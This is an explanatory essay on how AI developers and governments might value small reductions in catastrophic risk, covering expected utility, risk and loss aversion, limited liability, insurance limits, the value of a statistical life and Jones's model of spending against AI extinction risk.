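# How an AI developer should value small investments in safety: expected utility, risk aversion and loss aversion

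## What does it mean to buy a small reduction in risk?

Marginal safety spending is the next unit of money, computing power or delay that an AI developer gives up to make a catastrophe less likely. Valuing such spending is a problem in the economics of prevention, whose standard cases are fire, burglary and car accidents. The field draws on decision theory, the study of how people choose, or should choose, when they are unsure of the outcome.

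Suppose a company has finished training a new AI model and is ready to sell it. Its engineers put the chance that the release leads to a catastrophe at 2.0 percent. Two more weeks of testing would let them find and repair some faults, lowering the chance to 1.9 percent. The delay would lose the company sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, while the benefit would be almost impossible to see. If a thousand companies were in this position, about 20 of the releases would lead to catastrophe without the extra tests and about 19 with them. Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on how much the company has to lose, how it values what it would have left after a catastrophe, and how it treats a change in probability of one in a thousand.

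### Prevention, damage limitation and insurance

Economists call the two weeks of testing self-protection, or prevention, which means spending to lower the probability of a loss. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker founded this branch of economics in 1972. They distinguished self-protection from self-insurance, which means spending to make a loss smaller if it happens, and from market insurance, which means paying someone else to bear the loss. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives household examples. Stronger locks are self-protection because they make a break-in less likely. A sprinkler is self-insurance because it limits the damage once a fire has started. Good brakes are both, since they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

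The same categories apply to an AI developer. Testing before release is self-protection, the ability to withdraw a model within minutes of the first sign of harm is self-insurance, and a liability policy is market insurance. Releasing a model to a few hundred customers before everyone else resembles the brakes.

A running example shows how these measures move money in different ways. A developer is worth 100 units, where a unit may be any sum, such as a billion dollars. A catastrophe would leave it with 10. The baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe before any purchase, is 2 percent. The developer's expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 10 = 98.2 units. The table lists three purchases, each priced to leave this average unchanged.

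| Purchase | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Wealth without catastrophe | Wealth after catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 10 | 98.2 |
| Self-protection that halves the probability | 0.9 | 1% | 99.1 | 9.1 | 98.2 |
| Self-insurance that halves the loss | 0.9 | 2% | 99.1 | 54.1 | 98.2 |
| Full market insurance | 1.8 | 2% | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

Full insurance removes the gamble, and self-insurance raises the worst outcome from 10 to 54.1. Self-protection makes the worst outcome less likely but also slightly worse, because the developer has spent the 0.9 whether or not the catastrophe happens. Disliking risk is therefore a clear reason to buy either kind of insurance, but it counts both for and against buying self-protection.

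Ehrlich and Becker also found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people who can buy more of one want less of the other. But market insurance and self-protection can be complements, depending on how probable the loss is, so an insured person may spend more on prevention than an uninsured one. Insurance therefore does not always make people careless, although that is the usual worry.

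### The price of one percentage point

How much of its 100 units should the developer give up for one percentage point less risk? The answer is its willingness to pay, the most it could hand over without ending up worse off in its own estimation. Courbage and colleagues define this as the payment that makes the decision maker indifferent between buying and not buying. Let *d* be the payment and let *u* be the value function (economists also say utility function), a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. For a fall in risk from 2 to 1 percent, the payment solves

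0.02 · u(10) + 0.98 · u(100) = 0.01 · u(10 − d) + 0.99 · u(100 − d).

The left side is the developer's position if it buys nothing. On the right, the catastrophe is half as likely, and the developer is poorer by *d* whether or not it happens. If value is the amount of money, so that u(100) is 100, the equation gives *d* = 0.9, which is one percent of the 90 units at stake. At the same rate, the two weeks of testing, which reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, are worth 0.09 units. Arguments for paying more or less than this change the equation by using a different *u*, replacing the probabilities with other weights, or adding side effects of the purchase that the equation leaves out.

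A developer usually has to decide how much to spend on safety, however, such as whether to test for two, four or ten weeks. That decision depends on marginal value, the value that a little more spending adds. Suppose that spending 0.1 units on tests lowers the risk from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, and that spending another 0.1 lowers it only to 1.7 percent. If each percentage point is worth 0.9 units, the first reduction is worth 0.18 units and the second is worth 0.09. The developer should buy the first but not the second, which costs 0.01 units more than it is worth. It would have bought both if it had compared only the total benefit of 0.27 units with the total cost of 0.2.

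In the standard model in the survey by Courbage and colleagues, each additional unit of prevention lowers the probability of a loss by less than the one before, and the decision maker keeps spending until marginal cost rises to equal marginal benefit. Both are measured in utility, so spending the same amount of money can be a larger cost for one developer than for another.

### Value functions and aversion to risk

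Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the values of the possible outcomes. Unlike in expected value, these values, given by *u*, need not be linear in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose staying dry with the umbrella has a value of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without it 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on how far apart the values are as well as on their order. Likewise, a developer needs to know how much better 100 units are than 10, not just that they are better, to decide what a percentage-point reduction in risk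 is worth.

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli argued that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are. In his example, a lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which averages 10,000. It is sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats, but not for a pauper.

A value function with this property is concave, meaning that each further unit of wealth adds less value than the one before. The logarithm is a common choice. Using base 10 keeps the running example simple, because 10 units have a value of 1 and 100 units have a value of 2. Ten extra units add 0.30 in value for a developer that holds 10 units, but less than 0.05 for one that holds 90.

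Concavity produces risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. With a 2 percent risk, the logarithmic developer has an expected utility of 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.98, the same as from a certain 95.5 units. It would therefore prefer a certain 96 units to the gamble, even though the gamble averages 98.2. Whether risk aversion also makes it give up more for prevention depends on the baseline risk, and the table above gives a reason to doubt that it always does.

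### Curves, kinks and weights

Many people call anyone who avoids a gamble "risk averse", whatever the cause. In expected utility theory, the cause is a concave value function. But O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) point out in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* that other models also capture the basic intuition of risk aversion, and that these models have further implications. The most prominent alternatives are loss aversion and non-standard weighting of probabilities.

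Loss aversion depends on a reference point, the outcome against which others count as gains or losses. A company that ends the year worth 100 has gained 10 if its reference point was 90, and lost 10 if it was 110. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people value these gains and losses rather than their final wealth. A loss-averse person gives a loss more weight than a gain of equal size, so the value function has a kink at the reference point and is steeper below it than above.

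Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. They also asked how large a gain would make the students accept a gamble with even chances of winning that amount or losing a given sum. For a loss of $100, the median answer was $202. From all the choices, they estimated that the median student gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. The sample was small and the sums were modest, but the result has held up fairly well. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955.

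Curvature in a developer's value function matters most when much of its wealth is at stake, whereas a kink at its present wealth requires the same ratio of gain to loss at every size. A developer worth 100 units might be offered an even chance of losing 1 unit or winning a prize. With a logarithmic value function, it accepts once the prize exceeds 1.01 units, so it is almost indifferent to risk on this scale. If its value function is instead straight except for a kink that makes losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, it requires a prize of 2.25 units. When the possible loss rises to 90 units, the logarithmic developer requires a prize of 900 and the loss-averse one requires about 203.

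In 2000, Matthew Rabin used this contrast to criticize expected utility theory. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) gives one of his examples. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.10 at any level of wealth. If concave utility is the only reason, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Hardly anyone would do that, so something other than concavity probably explains why people turn down small gambles.

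Probability weighting changes how much each outcome counts, but leaves the curve and the kink as they were. The formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices gives a 5 percent chance of a loss a weight of about 11 percent. A developer who weighted probabilities this way and had a straight value function would give up about 10 units to remove a 5 percent chance of losing 90, although the average loss is only 4.5. The formula fits well only between about 5 and 95 percent. Tversky and Kahneman observed that below that range people may either greatly overweight a small probability or ignore it, so we know little about how they would weight the step from 2.0 to 1.9 percent.

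It is hard to tell from what someone pays which of these causes is at work, but the difference matters for the next decision. Barseghyan and colleagues show this with an imaginary insurance market in which every household faces a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000. Concave utility alone can explain the demand for full insurance, but so can less concave utility in households that treat the 5 percent chance as 10 percent. When they add a policy with a $2,500 deductible, the first explanation predicts more buyers than the second.

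### Survivable and terminal catastrophes

The running example describes a survivable catastrophe, after which the company still exists and money still matters to it. With 10 units left, the developer would miss any unit it had spent on prevention that failed. A terminal catastrophe, such as bankruptcy or human extinction, is one after which money no longer matters to the decision maker. The developer would then be no worse off for having spent money on tests. In the equation above, a single number for the terminal outcome, which doesn't depend on the payment, replaces both u(10) and u(10 − d).

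Whether a disaster is terminal depends on who is making the decision. Bankruptcy is terminal for a company but not for its creditors and former staff, who still need money afterward, while extinction is terminal for everyone.

A terminal loss is also harder to price. The economists Cook and Graham noted that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that a market can value properly, and that irreplaceable things need a separate theory. One common approach is to use a price based on people's choices about risks of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million per life that US policymakers use. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. No developer's balance sheet includes a comparable entry, so a company that counts only its own 100 units is valuing a much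 narrower loss.

### How developers choose and how they should

Expected utility theory can be used to predict what people do or to advise them on what they ought to do. Its record as a prediction is poor. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 156 money managers chose between $25,000 for certain and a gamble on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most took the certain sum. The researchers then removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and most managers now preferred the gamble. Removing the same amount from both options should not change the choice of anyone who maximizes expected utility, but 53 percent of the managers switched to the gamble.

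Evidence of this kind does not settle what a developer should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory's faulty predictions leave open whether people ought to follow it. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, in its *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) series, calls expected utility the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. Some philosophers think a rational person may dislike risk in ways that no value function captures.

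So even if developers are loss averse, it takes a separate argument to show that they should pay more or less for safety. Barseghyan and colleagues raise the same issue about insurance. If people overweight a probability because they misjudge it, an adviser has to decide whether to judge their choices by their mistaken beliefs or by the actual odds. Two boards might both offer 2 units for a percentage point of safety, one because it would find it very hard to get by on 10 units and the other because it thinks the catastrophe is twice as likely as it is. Better information about the odds would change only the second board's offer.

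## What is a small reduction worth to the developer, and what is it worth to society?

A risk-neutral developer values its hundredth billion dollars as much as its first. It therefore takes any gamble that raises its expected wealth, however widely the outcomes vary. Few companies behave exactly like this, but the case gives a simple rule for valuing safety investments, which risk aversion and loss aversion then modify.

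### The risk-neutral rule

Suppose a developer has wealth *W* if nothing goes wrong and would lose *L* in a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. Its expected wealth is W − pL. A safety measure that costs *c* and lowers the probability by Δp changes this to W − c − (p − Δp)L. The measure raises expected wealth when

c < Δp × L.

The developer should pay if the cost is less than the fall in probability times the loss. In the running example, cutting the probability of a 90-unit loss by one percentage point is worth 0.9 units. The rule does not depend on *W* or *p*, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 percent is worth as much as a fall from 50.0 to 49.9 percent, and a rich developer should pay no more than a poor one with the same amount to lose.

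*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the same rule to define the efficient level of care for anyone whose activity might harm others. If *x* is the spending on care, p(x) the resulting probability of an accident and *l* the harm, the efficient level minimizes x + p(x)l. At that level, 1 + p′(x)l = 0, where p′(x) is the change in probability from one more dollar, a negative number. This means the last dollar of care lowers the expected harm by one dollar.

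The smallest fall in probability that justifies a safety measure is its cost divided by the loss it could prevent. Tests that cost $200 million must lower the probability of a $1 billion loss by 20 percentage points, but for a $5 trillion loss, a fall of 1 in 25,000 is enough. The company could not confirm so small an effect from accident records, because it would have to release many thousands of models before the difference showed. It has to rely on its engineers' estimates, and an error of only 1 in 25,000 in those estimates would change the calculated benefit by $200 million, as much as the tests cost.

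### Whose losses count

The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count in *L*, and that choice can determine whether a safety measure is worth buying. Suppose a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, the developer is worth $800 billion, and a safety measure would cut the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The cut is worth $500 million to society, but only $80 million to the owners, because they can lose no more than the company's value. If the measure costs $200 million, buying it gains society $300 million on average and loses the owners $120 million. The same conflict arises at any price between $80 million and $500 million.

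The gap is narrower for a more valuable company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), it ended the day worth about $1.27 trillion based on its outstanding shares. Its fully diluted value, which also counts shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff, was $1.75 trillion.

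| Whose losses count | Loss in a catastrophe | Value of a 1-in-10,000 cut | Is a $200 million measure worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 trillion | $500 million | Yes |
| Owners of a company worth $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 million | No |
| Owners of a company worth $1.27 trillion | $1.27 trillion | $127 million | No |
| Owners of a company worth $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $175 million | No |

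Anthropic was briefly worth about $2 trillion at that morning's opening price, and at that value the owners in this example would break even. So whether a safety measure is financially worthwhile for the owners can change within a day's trading, even though the danger to the public stays the same.

The gap also affects whether a company releases a risky model. Suppose the $800 billion company would earn $2 billion from a release that carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The owners' expected loss is $800 million, so they gain from the release. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, so the company should hold the model back unless customers and others benefit by at least $3 billion.

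### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Limited liability caps the owners' loss. Under this legal rule, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but not their homes or savings. If a court orders a company to pay more than it has, the victims do not receive the rest. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof".

In Shavell's simplest example, a person with $30,000 might cause an accident that makes them liable for $100,000. They treat it as a $30,000 accident, because they would lose everything either way. In his business example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

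How much this weakens the incentive to take care depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell proves that under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. Under negligence, injurers start to take the efficient level of care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they might do.

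The $200 million measure shows why. Suppose the baseline risk is 1 in 1,000 and the owners' only loss in a catastrophe is the damages the company pays. Under strict liability, the company's expected damages are $800 million without the measure and $720 million with it. The measure saves $80 million in expected damages but costs $200 million, so the company does not buy it. Under a negligence rule, if the courts regard the measure as part of due care, a company that buys it pays $200 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe, while a company that does not buy it still expects to pay $800 million. The company therefore buys the measure, even though its loss is capped at the same $800 billion.

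A negligence rule works only if courts can tell which precautions a developer should have taken, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. The rule also does little to discourage risky releases, since a developer that has taken due care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs.

### What the law and insurers can do in 2026

Plaintiffs have begun to test how far existing liability law reaches. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites specialist insurers who put the largest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The same article cites Moody's Analytics on Section 230, the 1996 provision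 that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The provision may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes a House Democrat's draft bill, made public in October, that would make it easier to sue developers. Such a law would make a developer more likely to pay for the harm it causes, but the developer still could not pay more than it owns.

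Insurance could in principle remove the cap. If the law required a developer to insure the full $5 trillion, and the insurer could check its precautions, the developer would gladly spend $200 million on the measure because it would lower the fair premium by $500 million. But if the insurer cannot observe the measure, the premium stays the same, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to buy it. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover then leads to no care at all. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that asset and insurance requirements can shut out small firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

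A risk-neutral company would not buy such a policy unless it were required to. The company in the example would bear only $0.8 trillion of the $5 trillion loss, so 84 percent of a fair premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

In 2026, however, the tighter limit is on what insurers will sell. According to the Hindustan Times, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, one hundred-thousandth of $5 trillion. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the newspaper that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Even much smaller losses can exceed a developer's cover. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s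 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Many insurers are also excluding AI risks from their ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Specialist policies may still help, because insurers often test a model's error rate before setting the terms. These tests give insurers some of the knowledge of a developer's precautions that Shavell's argument requires.

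Direct regulation does not depend on what a developer could pay. If the law requires a test before release, a company has to run it even when doing so would lose its owners money. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

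Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable in the near term and would either cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also require testing and outside evaluation. But a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe would probably not count as a near-term risk, so the developer would still decide whether to remove it.

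A company's legal form may also require its directors to consider other people's losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The law does not set the weight each must receive. In the example, the measure costs $200 million and is worth $80 million to the owners and $420 million to everyone else. The directors would approve it if they valued each dollar of other people's losses at 29 cents or more.

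The form therefore allows a board to buy the measure but does not require it to, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to give in to business or political pressure. That promise may become expensive to keep. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the company has some $900 billion of commitments to pay for computing power and data centers, and that some safety advocates accuse it of abandoning earlier commitments.

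### When the owners would die too

Limited liability caps only financial losses, so the cap does not apply to human extinction, which would kill the developer's owners, directors and staff along with everyone else. To include their own survival in the calculation, they need to put a monetary value on a small change in their risk of death.

Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life for this group is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money for small changes in risk, and it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

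Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe choices such as buying smoke alarms or taking a dangerous job for higher wages. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

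In expected utility theory, the value of a statistical life is approximately u(w)/u′(w), the utility of being alive with wealth *w* divided by the utility of one more dollar. It usually rises with income, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, who also has a more comfortable life to lose.

At $10 million per life, a 1-in-10,000 cut in the risk of extinction is worth $1,000 to each person. For a company with 5,000 staff, that is $5 million, far less than the measure's $200 million cost. But 200,000 shareholders who valued their lives at this rate would together be willing to pay the full cost. The share price doesn't reflect this value, because nobody can spend the proceeds of a share after extinction. Even if the board counted it, it would be a small part of the total benefit, since the same cut is worth $340 billion to the 340 million people of the United States.

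### A government's cost-benefit test

A government that represents all those people can count their lives together. Shulman and Thornley apply the standard US method to a set of programs against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the programs would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They assume the programs would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points in that decade.

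The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such an event would kill at least five people in nine. The programs would therefore lower each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points and save, on average, 181,500 of 330 million American lives. At $7 million per life, the low end of the transportation department's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this sum by 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, which reduces it to $646 billion.

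The benefit is well above the cost, even though the calculation leaves out benefits to people in other countries and puts no separate value on humanity's survival. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and suggesting that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programs' benefits would still equal their costs if the true figure were only 0.06 percentage points.

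They leave out future generations for a political reason. If the loss of all future people counts as an overwhelming moral loss, even a tiny cut in extinction risk can justify extreme sacrifices today, which voters would reject. A cost-benefit test based on what citizens would pay for their own safety avoids this problem and still supports spending much more than governments do now.

Just as a reduction in risk can be worth more to society than to the developer, it can be worth more to a group of countries than to one of them. Shulman and Thornley describe a program that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

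### Jones's model of spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend to avoid extinction by AI. He takes AI development as given and considers only spending to make it safer. In earlier work, he had asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth.

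The model has one representative person, who stands for everyone. This person has income *y* in the present period and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. Extinction may happen once, at the end of the period, with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it does not happen, the person goes on to a future worth *V*, which a factor β discounts to the present. The problem is to choose *x* so as to maximize

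u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the value of the consumption given up to spend one more dollar on safety. The right side is the amount by which that dollar reduces the probability of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future. This is the risk-neutral rule again, with both sides measured in utility instead of money.

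Jones rearranges the condition so that it gives the share of income that society should spend, *s*:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, that multiple is about 180.

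Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for the first factor and 1% for the second. With these values, society should spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of its income on safety. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones reached the same answer by assuming that the risk is ten times smaller and spending is ten times as effective.

The full model also needs an assumption about how the risk falls as spending grows. Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1 percent, of which spending could remove at most half. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and that the danger arrives after ten years. With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table gives some of the cases in which Jones changes one assumption at a time.

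| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year | Remaining risk, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Spending can remove only 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
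| Some value for future generations | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to 13 percent.

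In this model, spending is not worthwhile when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Under Jones's approximate test, society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1. These are the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years in the period, and what society would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is one-fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the initial risk is instead 0.1 percent.

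### How far the figures hold

The large percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, society would pay at most 0.6 years' GDP to remove all of the removable risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but compares it with ten years of income as though that were one year's. Dividing the value of life by ten to correct this reduces the best spending in the baseline to zero, and the result of the short calculation from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent. The simulations use the same units, so their averages are probably too high as well. But with a higher initial risk of 5 percent, the best spending in the corrected model is about 8 percent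 of GDP a year.

The argument from the value of a statistical life still holds after this correction. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), or about $3.1 trillion over a decade. At $10 million for each of 340 million lives, that is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, which is about a tenth of a 1 percent risk. Jones lists the evidence on whether such spending is effective as an open question.

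Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, doubts that spending can reduce the risk much. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development drastically, which society will not do because AI is too valuable. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, similarly argues that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. Jones's model treats income as fixed, so it leaves out any growth that society gives up by going slower.

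This is a serious objection to a plan that costs several percent of GDP, but it matters less for one developer's next purchase. Two more weeks of testing cause a delay with a known cost, and the developer can include the lost sales in *c*. Amodei argues that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

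People also disagree about the probability of extinction. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that overconfidence and question wording can distort such answers, and quotes critics who think the organizers framed the survey around existential risk. Jones's baseline of 1 percent is well below these medians, and he told Gilson that even a risk this small justifies large expenditures. Correcting the units in the model weakens his argument, because optimal spending at 1 percent is then zero unless safety measures work better than he assumes.

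In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) questions whether society values its survival as highly as the sum of its members' lives. She looks at US spending on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her estimate, the program cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses as the value of a person's remaining life after ten years.

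Chevalier's figure assumes that further reductions in asteroid risk would have cost the same as the first. If they would have cost much more, the government could have had good reason to stop even if it values a life at more than $0.75 million. She also suggests that the public may misjudge very small probabilities. If so, low spending is a mistake and doesn't show what survival is worth. Some people would also value survival at more than the sum of present lives, because extinction prevents all future ones.

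If the catastrophe is extinction, the case for the $200 million measure is strong even at Chevalier's asteroid figure of $0.75 million per life. At that value, cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 is worth $75 to each American and $25.5 billion to the country. The dispute between Jones and Chevalier could change the right national budget by a factor of ten, but it doesn't change whether this measure is worth buying. At Chevalier's value, the measure is worth less than its cost only if it lowers the risk by less than about 1 in 1.3 million.

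But these are values for a society. In Jones's model, a representative person pays for safety and receives all of the benefit, so no one has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Chevalier points out that even a country would receive only part of the benefit, since its spending also protects other countries, and that those countries may prefer to let it pay. A single developer receives an even smaller share. Jones says that the actions of AI companies have huge effects on outsiders and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would fund measures worth $500 million to society but only $80 million to the owners of the company that could carry them out.

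## Does a concave value function make small reductions worth more?

A concave value function usually makes small reductions in risk worth more when the baseline risk is low. A developer with such a function minds a large loss out of proportion to its size, so it will pay more to make that loss less likely. But it also minds paying for safety and then suffering the catastrophe anyway, because the money it spent leaves it with even less. This second effect grows with the probability of catastrophe, and when the baseline risk is high enough, it outweighs the first.

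In the running example, a catastrophe cuts the developer's wealth from 100 units to 10. A risk-neutral developer would pay 0.90 units for each percentage point cut from the probability of catastrophe, whatever the baseline probability. A developer with a logarithmic value function would pay about 2.11 units per point at a baseline of 1 percent, but only 0.42 at 50 percent. The two would pay the same at a baseline of about 17 percent.

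### Marginal benefit and marginal cost

The benefit of a safety measure, measured in utility, is the fall in the probability of the worse outcome times the utility gap between the two outcomes, Δp × [u(100) − u(10)]. The cost is the money spent times its expected marginal utility. Marginal utility, written u′, is the value of one more unit of wealth, or the slope of the value function. The developer will have 10 units with probability *p* and 100 otherwise, so the expected marginal utility is p·u′(10) + (1 − p)·u′(100).

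Spending is worthwhile as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, so the most the developer will pay per unit of probability is

[u(100) − u(10)] ÷ [p·u′(10) + (1 − p)·u′(100)].

With natural logarithms, the slope is 1 divided by wealth, so it is 0.1 at 10 units and 0.01 at 100. The utility gap between those two levels is 2.303. Logarithms to base 10 would shrink the gap and the slopes in the same proportion, leaving the prices unchanged. At a baseline risk of 1 percent, the expected marginal utility is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109. Dividing 2.303 by 0.0109 gives a price of 211 units per unit of probability, or 2.11 per percentage point. At 50 percent, the expected marginal utility is about five times as high, at 0.055, and the price per percentage point falls to 0.42.

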